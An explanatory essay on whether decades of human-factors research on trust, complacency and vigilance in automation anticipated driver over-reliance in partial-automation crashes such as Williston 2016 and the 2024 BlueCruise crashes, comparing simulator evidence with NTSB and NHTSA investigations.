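# Did laboratory research on trust in automation anticipate the over-reliance found in partial-automation crashes?

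## Partial automation, over-reliance, and the two kinds of evidence

Partial driving automation steers a car and controls its speed at the same time, while a human driver watches the road and stays ready to take over. Examples include Tesla's Autopilot, which went on sale in October 2015, and Ford's BlueCruise. By 2015, psychologists and engineers had spent decades studying how people supervise automatic machinery, mostly in cockpits and control rooms, and much of their research found that people monitor reliable machines poorly. Since 2016, US investigators have examined crashes in which a partially automated car failed to react to something in its path and the driver also failed to react. Whether the earlier research anticipated these crashes depends a good deal on what over-reliance means and on what experimenters and crash investigators can each observe.

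### What the car does and what it leaves to the driver

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). SAE's *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) assigns the level to the feature in use, not to the car. The same car can be at Level 0 on a side street and at Level 1 when the driver switches on adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and keeps a distance from the vehicle ahead while the driver steers. Adding automatic steering brings the car to Level 2, partial automation, which controls both speed and steering. The scale excludes automatic emergency braking because it acts only for an instant.

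The big change in the driver's role comes between Levels 2 and 3. *Levels of Automation*, a one-page chart from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle regulator, captions Levels 0, 1 and 2 "You drive, you monitor." At Level 3, according to the chart, the system drives and the person must take over on request. At Level 4 the person is a passenger within a limited area, and at Level 5 a passenger anywhere. "Self-driving" usually means something near the top of this scale, and NHTSA states that no vehicle on sale in the United States qualifies. To the driver, though, a Level 2 car on a clear highway can behave just like a self-driving one for an hour at a time.

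SAE defines each level of automation by the role that the design expects of the driver. In SAE's terms, someone who stops watching the road still has the role of driver but is neglecting it. This convention is sensible for engineers, but it assumes that people can do the job, which psychologists treat as an open question.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and makes recommendations but does not regulate, described BlueCruise in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). The system combines adaptive cruise control with a function that keeps the car centred in its lane. Drivers can use it with their hands on the wheel on most roads with clear lane markings, at up to 113 mph. The hands-free mode works only on certain highways that a supplier has mapped in detail, with a top cruising speed of 80 mph. A system's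 operational design domain is the set of roads, speeds and conditions in which it should work. For driver monitoring, a camera on the steering column follows the driver's eyes and head, and the car issues an alert if the driver looks away for five continuous seconds.

The controls make the driver's remaining job look more obvious than it is. Above 65 mph, Ford's adaptive cruise control by design does not slow for a stationary vehicle that its sensors have never registered as moving. Ford chose this because, at long range, the sensors can mistake a sign or an overpass for a stopped car, and braking hard by mistake endangers the traffic behind. The owner's manual lists limitations in general terms and omits the 65 mph rule. Emergency braking may still activate, but Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect current radar-and-camera systems to brake for a stopped car at night and at highway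 speed. So a driver may approach a stopped car without the system slowing or sounding an alarm. Researchers call this a silent failure, in contrast to a takeover request, in which a warning prompts the driver to resume control.

### Trust, reliance and the ways they go wrong

Lee and See (2004) distinguish trust from reliance in *Trust in Automation*, a review of research on the subject. They define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Reliance is a behaviour, and it is what people mean when they say that a driver who stopped watching "trusted" the car too much. Trust makes reliance more likely but doesn't determine it, because workload, confidence in one's own skill and the effort of switching the system on also matter. A tired driver might rely on a system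 she thinks mediocre, while another might trust it completely and still steer by hand because he likes driving. A questionnaire about trust is therefore a poor substitute for a record of what the driver did.

Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Overtrust exceeds the system's abilities and tends to lead to misuse, while distrust falls short of them and tends to lead to disuse. A subtler failure of calibration is poor resolution, where large changes in the system's ability produce only small changes in the person's trust. For example, a driver may feel equally safe following a moving truck and approaching a parked one. Another is low specificity, where a person trusts the machine as a whole instead of judging each function separately, so a driver who sees excellent lane-keeping also trusts the brakes.

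The term misuse comes from Parasuraman and Riley, who in 1997 defined four terms that human-factors research still uses. Use is voluntarily switching automation on or off. Misuse is over-reliance, which can lead people to monitor badly or make biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped, often after too many false alarms. Designers or managers commit abuse when they automate whatever they can, with little thought for human performance, and leave people to do the rest. One crash can involve both misuse and abuse, and the choice of term partly determines whether the driver or the manufacturer has to change.

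Complacency is a narrower concept that means checking automation less often than its failures warrant, usually because it has worked well so far. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found it in people doing several tasks at once, when manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. A known weakness of the concept is that calling a person complacent only because she missed a failure explains nothing. A sounder test compares how often she checked with how often she should have checked. In a laboratory, the experimenter sets the failure rate and can at least try to work out how often checking was needed. Nobody has that figure for a car on a public road, although the risk of a collision makes it hard to argue for much less than continuous watching.

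The NTSB draws its definition of over-reliance from Parasuraman and Riley. A driver over-relies on automation by leaving it switched on "without properly monitoring it", by using it where its designers did not intend it to work, or both. Under this definition, even an attentive driver can over-rely on the system by using it on a road it was not designed for.

Laboratory researchers and crash investigators use the word "misuse" somewhat differently. Lee and See describe misuse as inadvertent. In *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*, a summary of lessons from its automated-vehicle cases, the NTSB states that complacency can lead either to unintentional mind-wandering or to "intentional misuse", and the board's 2026 report gives texting and watching videos as examples of intentional misuse. The 1997 sense of misuse covers both. But an experiment showing that attention drifts does not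 predict that drivers will play games on their phones.

Mode confusion is a different error, in which a driver acts on a false belief about which functions are on. In the Autopilot versions that NHTSA examined, turning the wheel firmly enough cancelled the automatic steering but could leave the cruise control on. A driver who missed the change would be in a car that maintained its speed but no longer kept itself in its lane. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes crashes in which this seems to have happened. Such a driver might have had well-calibrated trust in the steering and been wrong only about whether it was on.

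### Inside a simulator study

In a typical driving-simulator study, a few dozen people, often students or licensed drivers who answered an advertisement, each spend an hour or two in a mock-up car facing a projected road. After some practice, they switch on the automation and supervise it, perhaps while reading or doing a task on a screen. The experimenter's software then stages a failure, with or without a takeover request. For example, the car may approach a stopped vehicle without braking, or drift where the lane markings end. Computers log the time from the start of the failure to the first braking or steering, and whether there is a collision. An eye tracker records the participants' gaze, and they may fill in a questionnaire about trust. Other participants drive the same road manually. If participants are randomly assigned to drive with or without automation, the experimenter can attribute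 a difference in the results to the automation.

Much of the older work on complacency did not involve driving. MITRE (2021) summarises one such study, in which 40 undergraduates completed two 40-minute sessions a day apart. They watched an automated system for failures while managing fuel and doing a tracking task by hand. Students who scored high on a scale of proneness to complacency did worse at both monitoring and tracking. Scores on that scale also correlated with boredom-proneness, at about 0.60. The researchers concluded that personality affects who becomes complacent. The study could not show how the same students would behave after six months with the system, or with their own lives at risk.

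The simulator's great strength is control over timing, which lets researchers isolate the effect of a glance away from the road in a way no crash investigation can. A simulator study by Horrey and Wickens, which the NTSB cites, concerned manual driving, but the method is the same. Rare hazards began only after drivers had looked back at the road from a display inside the car, and drivers then had about 2.5 seconds before impact. After glances of more than 1.6 seconds at the display, they took 2 seconds on average to respond and collided more often. After glances of under 1.1 seconds, they took 1.5 seconds on average and never collided.

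Experimental control also has a drawback, because the experimenter decides how often things go wrong. The NTSB compares two laboratory studies of brief road scenes. When half the scenes contained a hazard, people could detect it from less than half a second of footage. When only one scene in a hundred did, they missed sudden, obvious hazards in 57% of trials. An experiment that stages frequent failures to save time therefore gives participants a reason to expect trouble that ordinary drivers lack, so its results will tend to overstate how well drivers notice problems.

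### How investigators reach a finding

The NTSB investigates one accident, or a few related ones, at a time. According to the NTSB's *The Investigative Process*, its staff gather facts at the scene and afterwards, reconstruct the sequence of events, and draft a report with a probable cause, usually aiming to finish within 12 to 24 months. The report is either approved by a senior official or taken to a public meeting of the board. According to NTSB (2024) guidance, the board's five members, who are nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, vote on the cause. Manufacturers can join the investigation as "parties", supplying expertise and checking the facts. They take no part in the analysis but may submit their own proposed findings, as the NTSB's *The Party System* explains. The investigation is meant to prevent similar accidents, and federal rules exclude blame and liability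 from it, as the National Agricultural Aviation Association's *NTSB Investigation Process* notes.

A February 2024 crash in San Antonio, Texas, shows how the NTSB infers over-reliance from crash evidence. A Ford Mustang Mach-E in hands-free BlueCruise hit a stationary Honda at about 75 mph, killing the Honda's driver. Investigators calculated that the Honda had been in clear view for 1,300 feet, or about 12 seconds, and found no braking or evasive steering in the Ford's records. The gaze camera recorded the Ford driver looking at the road for only one of the last five seconds, and never for more than 0.4 seconds at a time. He told police that he was looking at the navigation screen for directions to a charging station. He had owned the car since it was new, had driven it more than 11,000 miles, and evidently understood the system. The NTSB concluded that the driver's distraction caused the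 crash and stemmed from over-reliance.

Measurements support the finding that the driver was distracted. The evidence that he over-relied on the automation is weaker, because people also look at screens when they drive by hand, and nobody can know what he would have done that evening with BlueCruise switched off. The board inferred over-reliance from his pattern of glances, his familiarity with the system, and two earlier alerts that had failed to bring his attention back for long. Its wider analysis also cites laboratory research on complacency going back to 1993. This is a reasonable way to interpret a crash, but it means that a finding of over-reliance is not wholly independent of the research it might be used to test.

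NHTSA instead investigates whether a design creates an unreasonable risk across a whole population of vehicles. Its investigators first screen complaints, warranty data and injury reports. According to an archived account, *NHTSA's Process for Issuing a Recall*, no set number of reports is needed to open a case. The agency allots four months to a preliminary evaluation and twelve to the engineering analysis that may follow, according to an NHTSA presentation. At each stage it can close the case, take it further or seek a recall.

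In its Autopilot investigation, NHTSA reviewed 956 reported crashes, 446 of them in detail, using video and vehicle logs where available. It set aside 377 because it could not classify them, another vehicle was at fault, or Autopilot was not fully engaged or had no bearing on the crash. For 109 head-on impacts with something in the car's path, it could estimate how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard. It also tested cars and compared Autopilot with rival systems, and judged that Tesla had combined weak checks on driver engagement with a system that placed very few limits on its use. Tesla filed a recall in December 2023, conceding that Autopilot's controls might be insufficient in certain circumstances.

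The two agencies can therefore attribute the same inattentive driver's crash to different causes. In San Antonio, the NTSB put the driver's distraction first and the car's failure to detect the Honda second. In its Autopilot finding, NHTSA emphasized the design. Neither finding is an estimate of how much of the inattention the automation caused.

### What a recorder can show about a driver

Nearly all new cars in the United States carry an event data recorder, which saves vehicle data such as speed from just before a crash. For years federal rules required only five seconds of data, with two readings a second. NHTSA raised this in 2024 to 20 seconds at ten readings a second, but the rules still do not require recorders to save whether partial automation was on. Manufacturers choose what else to save. In San Antonio, Ford's BlueCruise module saved no data from the crash. In a second fatal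 Mach-E crash, in Philadelphia eight days later, the module saved two seconds, too little for the NTSB to establish when the car ahead had swerved and revealed the stopped vehicles. Reading the automation data required Ford's help and, for the gaze module, a special tool from its supplier.

Even a camera pointed at the driver's face does not measure attention reliably. In the Philadelphia crash, the log recorded the driver's gaze as on the windshield throughout the last five seconds, but a single saved image from two seconds before impact showed what looked like a phone in her hand. Investigators put a test driver in the same posture, with a phone at the top of the steering wheel, and the system classified staring at the phone as looking through the windshield. The Philadelphia driver had also been drinking, which is another possible explanation for her lack of response. Steering-wheel sensors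 are cruder still, because they register only force on the wheel.

No device records what a driver believed the car would do, so investigators depend on interviews, past behaviour and inference. The NTSB could not interview the Philadelphia driver.

### What would count as having anticipated the crashes

The claim that people monitor automation badly is so general that almost any crash would seem to support it. A prediction deserves credit only if it could more easily have been wrong, and its date is the easiest thing to check. Tesla released Autopilot in October 2015, and the first death that the NTSB investigated in a car under partial automation occurred in May 2016, at Williston, Florida. Research published before the release could not have drawn on how Autopilot's owners behaved. A paper from the seven months in between could have drawn on their early behaviour, but not on the investigation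 of a death.

Whether the laboratory research anticipated these crashes depends partly on whether it identified the right mechanism. A driver may look straight at a hazard without taking it in, be looking at a phone, or see the hazard and assume that the car will brake. An experiment on slow reactions in drivers who are watching the road does not explain a crash in which the driver never looked up, even if both failures lead to the same kind of collision.

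Laboratory research may have predicted the direction of the effect but greatly underestimated its size. In Horrey and Wickens's simulator, response times for long and short glances differed by half a second, while the San Antonio driver had a clear view for about 12 seconds and did nothing. The comparison needs some caution because drivers who react in time mostly avoid crashes and so don't appear in crash investigations.

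It also matters whether the failure was silent, how long the person had used the system, what sort of road it was, and whether the design let the driver take their hands off the wheel and their eyes off the road. A result from students who watched dials for 40 minutes may apply to a commuter who has driven 11,000 miles with the system, but that requires evidence.

Studies from after May 2016 cannot show that researchers anticipated the over-reliance found in the crashes, because a researcher who has read the Williston report knows which failure to stage, which distraction to offer and roughly what to expect. If drivers in the simulator then behave as the crash drivers did, the result still supports the investigators' reading, and the experiment can add information that a wreck can't provide, such as how the same people drive with the automation off. The date is a particular problem for field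 trials, in which people drive an instrumented car on their own trips for weeks. These trials come closest to ordinary use, but nobody could run one on a production system until people could buy the cars.

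## Missing the rare failure of a system that nearly always works

Long before any production car could steer itself, psychologists had an explanation for why people supervising a machine sometimes don't react when it fails. After the machine has worked well for a long time, they check it less often, so they aren't looking when the failure comes. The explanation depends mostly on this drop in checking, which is also the hardest part to observe, whether in a laboratory or after a crash.

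Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) made the argument about industrial process plants, with a few examples from the cockpit. Bainbridge pointed out that companies install automatic control because it does the job better than a human operator, then ask the operator to make sure it is doing the job. She doubted that anyone could do this well, partly because of research on vigilance, the ability to keep watching for something that seldom happens. Citing Mackworth (1950), she wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. She also thought that a machine's good record would make people careless, and that operators would not monitor automatic controls effectively "if they have been operating acceptably for a long period."

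An operator's vigilance fades with time on watch, whereas a system's good record changes what the operator expects, so it could make someone careless from the first minute of a shift. These are different problems, although they often occur together. Bainbridge cited experiments for the half-hour limit on vigilance but none for the effect of a good record.

She doubted most of the remedies. Managers had tried to enforce attention by making operators keep a log, but people "can write down numbers without noticing what they are." Staging extra failures would only make operators distrust the system. Automatic control could also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until nobody could save the process, so she wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". Where a failure could do damage within seconds, as in some nuclear reactors, she thought only an automatic response would be quick enough.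 In her view, if engineers could not supply a reliable one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, they should not build the process. A driver closing on an obstacle at highway speed also has only seconds to respond.

Checking a reliable system less often is partly sensible, just as people don't inspect the cable before getting into a lift. But a driver who checks too seldom has almost no chance of finding out that he does. Suppose, for illustration, that a car fails to brake for something in its path once in 10,000 miles, and that its driver is looking elsewhere half the time. On a 40-mile trip, there is a 1 in 500 chance that the car fails while he is looking elsewhere. He will almost certainly get home safely, and the trip will seem to confirm that looking away does no harm. If the car were more reliable, he would have even fewer chances to learn otherwise.

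### Steady automation and a second job

Ten years after Bainbridge's paper, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported what they called the first empirical evidence that complacency affects performance. Their two experiments used 40 people and a PC flight simulation, in four 30-minute sessions. Participants did a tracking task and managed fuel by hand while automation monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. Participants had to catch the malfunctions that the automation missed.

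The researchers varied the automation's reliability, meaning the percentage of malfunctions that it detected. Reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants whose automation had constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than those whose automation alternated.

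As far as this comparison shows, constant behaviour made people worse at monitoring the automation. That isn't quite the same as showing that reliable machines make people complacent, because some of the people in the constant condition had automation of low reliability. People whose automation got worse and then better had repeated reminders that they could not take it for granted.

Partial driving automation seems variable by this standard, since it handles some situations well and others badly, but the variation can protect drivers only if they notice it. If a car cannot detect crossing traffic, its driver may see no sign of this until another vehicle crosses its path. Until then, the system may seem as steady as the constant automation in the experiment, and much more reliable.

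Parasuraman and colleagues also tested people whose only task was monitoring the automation. These participants detected failures very efficiently, and it made no difference whether the automation's reliability was constant or variable. Similarly, the results of an earlier experiment with a simulated air-traffic-control display did not support its designers' expectation that people would grow less alert and miss more conflicts between aircraft when a computer aid helped look for them.

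The experimental effect therefore depended on having a second task. This suggests a more precise account than Bainbridge's, and it conflicts with hers in one respect. If people cannot watch a quiet display for more than half an hour, participants with only a display to watch should have struggled too, although the 30-minute sessions may have been too short to show it. In a more recent study, people spent 40 minutes in a simulated partially automated car with no task except looking out for hazards, and they got worse at detecting them as the drive went on.

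A driver whose car has taken over the steering and the pedals has less to do than before, and if he gives his spare attention to the road, he might monitor quite well, at least for a while. The 1993 result predicts trouble only if something else takes up his attention. He would have to find that distraction himself, because no one assigns him competing work as the researchers did in the laboratory.

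### The first failure is the one that matters

The automation in the 1993 experiment failed repeatedly because the researchers needed repeated failures to calculate detection rates, whereas a driver may go months without seeing a serious failure. Molloy and Parasuraman addressed this in 1996 by having the automation fail only once in a session. People with several tasks to do were more likely to miss that failure if it came late in the session than if it came early. This design gives coarse results, because it shows only whether each participant caught the one failure, but it is closer to the situation of a driver who meets one stopped truck in a year.

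Drivers in a later study missed the first failure far more often than the second. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving on workload* (De Winter, Happee and colleagues, 2014), a review of experiments on automated driving, describes a test by Young in 2000 in which drivers had to brake in a critical situation. Of 44 participants, 16 responded on the first trial and 36 on the second, so the share who failed to respond fell from 64% to 18%.

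The first trial matters most on the road, because a driver who fails it at 70 mph may not get a second. The improvement also suggests that most of the people who failed were able to respond but hadn't expected to need to.

### Early tests in driving simulators

When adaptive cruise control reached consumer cars in 1995, a few researchers were already asking whether drivers would have the same problems as pilots. In *From Fly-by-Wire to Drive-by-Wire*, Stanton and Marsden took aviation as the model for automation in cars and worried that drivers would rely on it too heavily and use it beyond its design limits. These concerns closely match the two parts of the NTSB's later definition of over-reliance.

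Stanton, Young and McCaulder tested drivers in 1997 with an adaptive cruise control system that failed in an emergency. The system had reduced the drivers' mental workload, and a third of them did not regain control in time to avoid a collision. *Automotive automation* (Young and Stanton, 1997) described early results from the Southampton driving simulator, where a significant proportion of drivers could not effectively take back control after the automation failed.

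Young and Stanton thought underload explained the drivers' behaviour better than complacency did. By underload they meant that the task had become so undemanding that drivers no longer gave it enough attention. The two explanations can suggest opposite remedies. Giving underloaded drivers more to do might help, but in the 1993 experiment people monitored worse when they had more to do. The explanations are compatible if the kind of work matters, so that steering keeps a driver's attention on the road while managing fuel, or doing a similar task on a touchscreen, takes it away. A simulator test that counts only collisions cannot show whether a driver was underloaded or complacent.

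Nilsson's 1995 simulator study came closer to the situation in many later crashes. Drivers approached a stationary queue of traffic, and those using adaptive cruise control collided with the queue more often than those driving without the system. The automation in the flight simulation missed malfunctions it was supposed to catch, whereas the cruise control was not designed to handle a stationary queue. The drivers needed to recognise this limit and brake, but a driver who expects the car to slow down cannot tell a design limit from a breakdown.

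*Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control* describes a later experiment in which 26 drivers encountered a stationary vehicle in the cruising lane of a simulated highway. The risk of collision was higher with adaptive cruise control than in manual driving, both for people who already used it and for people who did not. Among the users, beliefs about how the system would behave in that situation correlated strongly with the safety margin they kept. Trust in the system had no influence on how participants drove. This fits Lee and See's distinction between trust and reliance. It also suggests that some apparent excessive trust may be a specific mistake about what the car can detect.

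De Waard, van der Hulst and colleagues (1999), in *Reply to Comments on 'Driver Behavior in an Emergency Situation'*, answered comments on an experiment in which 20 people took simulated test rides on an automated highway, where cars would drive themselves in close-packed columns called platoons. While the participant's car was leading a platoon, another vehicle cut in just ahead and the automation failed to respond properly. The gap would shrink to 10 centimetres unless the driver took control of the speed, but half of the participants did nothing.

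That result is startling, but with 20 people the true proportion could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter to about three-quarters. In some of the experiment's rides, the car followed the one ahead by only a quarter of a second, so some participants may have taken a tiny gap for normal operation. The comments and the reply partly discussed using a simulator to study such questions. A person who does nothing in a simulator risks very little, and may be curious to see what the machine will do.

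How obvious the failure is also matters. In 2013 a separate team, Nilsson, Strand, Falcone and Vinter, compared several failures of adaptive cruise control. De Winter and colleagues report that the most dangerous was a partial loss of braking, which was worse than a complete loss and led to a collision with the car ahead in 43% of cases. When a car slows only a little, its driver has a reason to wait and see whether it will slow more, which is roughly what Bainbridge feared when she asked for automation that fails obviously.

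Not every experiment found a problem, and those that did mostly involved failures that came without a warning. In one study, sixty people drove for 35 minutes in the National Advanced Driving Simulator, a US research facility, with adaptive cruise control that could handle all but two severe braking events. The drivers received warnings that combined an icon with a sound, a vibrating seat, a pulse of the brakes or all of them. The system did not make them less safe in those two events, contrary to what Stanton and his colleagues had found. De Winter and colleagues likewise cite evidence that drivers who were not watching the road could avoid a stationary object if a takeover request came five to seven seconds in advance.

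De Winter and colleagues object more generally that poor responses to staged failures do not show that automated driving is unsafe, because the failures will not happen if the automation is reliable. This is correct but incomplete. The experiments estimate how often people miss a failure once it has occurred, and the danger on the road depends on that rate multiplied by how often failures occur. The two are linked through complacency, because people check less as failures become rarer. Better automation could still make driving safer overall, even if a larger share of its failures ended in a crash. The simulator studies could not show which effect would be larger. The experiments in the review lasted an hour on average and three hours at most, and nearly all of those in its main comparison took place in simulators.

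Some specialists were nevertheless sure that drivers could not supervise automation reliably. Jacoby and Schuster wrote in 1997 that a driver without moment-to-moment control "cannot be relied upon to act as a monitor". Two years later Farber called relying on drivers in this way "simply preposterous", although he warned that a single drive in an automated car would not show how people would really behave. Others thought that a human supervisor was essential and that designers should keep the driver active. Omae and colleagues asked 30 members of the public who had just tried a highly automated car on the road whether they would want one that they had to supervise, and 23 said no.

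In May 2016, Casner, Hutchins and Norman drew on experience with pilots to warn that drivers would find it hard to stay attentive to a car that did most of the driving. They argued in *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine, that drivers would also often have much less time than a pilot to recover when they had to take over. Autopilot was already on sale, so the article is weaker evidence of foresight than the work of the 1990s. But it was about cars that people could buy, and it appeared in the same month as the crash at Williston.

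### Williston, May 2016

On May 7, 2016, a 40-year-old man was driving his Tesla Model S east on US Highway 27A in Florida when an oncoming truck turned left across his side of the road. The Tesla hit the trailer at 74 mph, passed underneath it and lost its roof, and the driver died. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) reconstructs the trip using data Tesla recovered from the car.

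Autopilot had been active for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip. During those 37 minutes the car detected the driver's hands on the wheel seven times, for a total of 25 seconds, or about 1% of the time. The longest stretch between alerts without a detected hand was nearly six minutes. The instrument panel displayed a message to hold the wheel seven times, followed in six cases by a chime but never by the second, louder chime.

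His last recorded action was to set the cruising speed to 74 mph, 9 mph over the limit, 1 minute and 51 seconds before the impact. After that he did not brake, steer or touch the Autopilot controls. The car did not brake or sound a collision warning either, because the system never identified the truck.

He had time to see the truck, in daylight and clear weather with the sun behind him. Investigators calculated from the shape of the road and the car's speed that the two drivers could have had up to 10.4 seconds to see and respond to each other. That is an upper limit on his warning, because a witness saw the Tesla come over the crest before the truck began its turn, and a truck waiting in a turning lane is not yet an emergency. Highway guidelines allow such a truck 8.2 seconds to make the turn, so the trailer was probably crossing his path for at least several seconds. The NTSB concluded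 that either driver had enough time to prevent the crash.

Neither Tesla nor its competitors had designed their systems to handle this situation. NHTSA surveyed a dozen manufacturers and several suppliers, and none said that their emergency braking systems through model year 2016 were meant to brake for a vehicle crossing the car's path. In tests, the Tesla avoided most rear-end collisions but did not respond effectively to crossing vehicles. NHTSA closed its first investigation in January 2017 without finding a defect. In that respect, the crash resembles Nilsson's stationary queue more than the malfunctions of the 1993 experiment.

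The driver's recent experience would have given him little reason to expect this. On that trip alone, the cruise control had detected a vehicle ahead seven times, and nothing in the NTSB account suggests that it handled any of them badly. A driver could easily conclude from this that the car detects trucks, but his experience showed at most that it detected vehicles travelling ahead of it in the same direction. Lee and See would call this poor resolution, since the driver's trust would not fall when the car's ability did. For the last 95 seconds there was no vehicle ahead, so the driver could not observe how the cruise control responded to one.

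Much of this matches the laboratory account. The automation had been working, the driver was doing very little, and he did not respond to a failure that an attentive person could have seen. Research from the 1990s had found that people supervising automation that had recently worked well could miss a silent failure. The simulator studies had even recorded the same outcome in drivers who had used the automation for an hour or less. This driver had bought his car new in 2015, so he may have had months to get used to Autopilot.

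The drop in checking is much less certain. The NTSB acknowledged that a driver can touch the wheel without looking at the road. A driver can also watch the road carefully with his hands in his lap, so the 25 seconds prove that this driver ignored Tesla's instruction to keep his hands on the wheel, but not that he had stopped looking. His slow responses to the on-screen message are slightly better evidence that he had, although someone watching the road might also miss text on the instrument panel. If he touched the wheel only to silence the alerts, he was acting somewhat like Bainbridge's operators, who filled in the log without noticing the numbers.

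Investigators also could not establish whether anything else was competing for the driver's attention, a condition on which the 1993 result depended. Phone records showed no call or text near the time of the crash, but examinations of his phone and one of his laptops were inconclusive because both were damaged. Tests for alcohol and other drugs were negative, and there was no evidence of fatigue. The NTSB concluded that he was not paying attention to driving but could not determine why.

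In its probable cause, the board nevertheless attributed the crash to the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the car driver's "inattention due to overreliance on vehicle automation". It added that Autopilot's design had contributed by letting him disengage from driving for long periods and use the system in ways that went against Tesla's guidance. Blaming over-reliance can be reconciled with the finding that the reason for his inattention was unknown. The investigators may have believed, without knowing what he was doing or thinking about, that he would not have stopped paying attention for so long in a car he had to steer. They based the finding of over-reliance on his long periods with his hands off the wheel and on his use of Autopilot on roads Tesla had not intended it for.

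That belief is reasonable, and the experiments of the 1990s support it, but as in San Antonio, nobody can know how the driver would have behaved without the automation. He might have assumed that the truck would wait for him. He had committed eight speeding violations in about five years and may have been more willing than most to take risks in any car. The car did not record where he was looking, so he may have been looking down for the whole approach, or he may have been looking at the road without noticing the truck crossing it.

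## No reaction to hazards in plain view

Drivers in most experiments on automated driving take back control within about three seconds, but most of those experiments warn them. The driver at Williston got no warning about the truck. A driver who gets a takeover request knows that there is a problem, that the car will not solve it and that he needs to act at once. After a silent failure, he must look at the right part of the road, recognise the hazard and realise that the car is not going to respond before he can brake or steer.

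A driver using partial automation has to realise that the car won't respond to a hazard, a step that manual driving doesn't involve. For a second or two, a car that will brake late behaves exactly like one that won't brake at all, so even an attentive driver could spend most of the time he has to react waiting to see whether the car will brake.

Whether the car warns the driver also affects how researchers measure reaction time. After a takeover request, they measure from the moment the sound or icon appears. After a silent failure, they have to choose a starting point, such as the moment the obstacle comes into view, when the driver may not have been looking. Some researchers use "silent failure" only for a system that isn't working as designed and "system limitation" for something the car was never able to do, but the driver gets no warning in either case.

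### Reaction times after a warning

In 2013 Gold and colleagues ran a simulator experiment whose measures many later researchers adopted. They timed how long drivers took to look up from what they were doing, look at the road, put their hands on the wheel and intervene, which meant turning the wheel by at least 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal by at least 10%. Drivers had five or seven seconds to deal with a hazard. *It's about time!* (Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza, 2022) reports that these drivers did worse than in manual driving. They steered late, left their lane, or put the car through accelerations two to three times as great. So even with a warning, a driver could take over quickly and still drive badly for the next few seconds.

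Six years later, *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 such studies with 4,556 participants. Across 520 experimental conditions, average takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

That range is so wide partly because drivers take longer to respond when they have more time. An earlier review that Zhang and colleagues cite found average takeover times of 1.14 seconds when drivers had three seconds available, 2.05 with four, 2.69 with six and 3.04 with seven. Zhang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing a driver's ability to respond from the motivation to respond quickly. A driver with plenty of time checks the mirrors and sits up before touching the controls. It would therefore be a mistake to add the 2.72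 seconds to a crash timeline as if it were a biological limit.

Other differences came from comparing conditions within the same study. Holding a device such as a phone added an average of 1.33 seconds to drivers' takeover time, while looking at a display they did not have to hold added 0.29 seconds. Drivers were one second faster the second time they had to take over. They were also 0.58 seconds faster with a takeover request than without one.

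That last figure, a delay of about half a second after a silent failure, reflects only the drivers who reacted. A participant who never reacts has no takeover time, and the researchers who ran the experiments left such people out of their averages. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the averages too low. If a warning helps mainly by getting more people to respond at all, comparing average response times will miss most of its benefit.

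### Watching the obstacle and hitting it

A simulator experiment from before Autopilot went on sale came closer to the failures that investigators later examined. In *Semi-automated versus highly automated driving in critical situations caused by automation failures*, Strand, Nilsson and colleagues (2014) had 36 people drive a moving-base simulator. Some had only adaptive cruise control, while others also had automatic steering. The automation then lost some or all of its ability to slow the car. Drivers coped worse when more of the driving was automated, which suggests that automatic steering made it harder for them to recover from a braking failure, even though the steering had not failed.

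Drivers in this experiment also handled a complete loss of braking worse than a partial one, but a year earlier some of the same researchers had reported that a partial loss was the most dangerous. With groups this small, it is uncertain which failure is worse. The effect of adding automated steering matters more here, because automated steering is the difference between Level 1 and Level 2.

The clearest evidence about drivers who are watching the road comes from a test track in Sweden. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018), Volvo researchers described three experiments with 106 drivers, 76 of whom faced an obstacle that the car would not avoid. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues later reviewed the video of those 76 drivers frame by frame in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (2021).

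Each driver supervised a Volvo for 30 minutes while it followed another car at up to 70 km/h (43 mph). A person in the back seat simulated the automation, so it was almost perfect. Before the drive, the researchers told drivers that they had to supervise the car, that they could brake or steer at any time, and that the car might not handle things such as objects in the lane. If a driver looked away for too long or too often, the car displayed a reminder.

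After half an hour the cars came over a crest, and a stationary object, either a garbage bag or an inflatable car, appeared 206 metres, or about 11 seconds, ahead. The lead car then hid the object again until swerving out of the lane about three seconds before the test car would reach it. The test car did not brake, steer away or give a warning.

Of the 76 drivers, 21 hit the object. All but one of the participants kept their eyes on the road throughout the last two seconds. None of the 21 braked, about half never steered, and about a third never put a hand on the wheel. The crash rate was almost the same for the inflatable car (27%) and the bag (28%), so it is unlikely that most of these drivers decided that a bag was safe to run over.

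Holding the wheel made little difference either. The researchers had told 30 of the participants to keep their hands on it, and nine of them crashed, compared with 12 of the other 46. A hand on the wheel helps a driver avoid a stopped car only if he decides to turn it. However, a simulator study by Hussain and colleagues found that drivers reacted faster to silent failures when they kept their hands on the wheel.

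The drivers in these crashes may have looked at the object without noticing it, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. *On investigating drivers' attention allocation during partially-automated driving* describes the classic demonstration, in which people counting passes between basketball players failed to see a woman with an umbrella walk across the court. A driver lost in thought could miss a stopped car in the same way.

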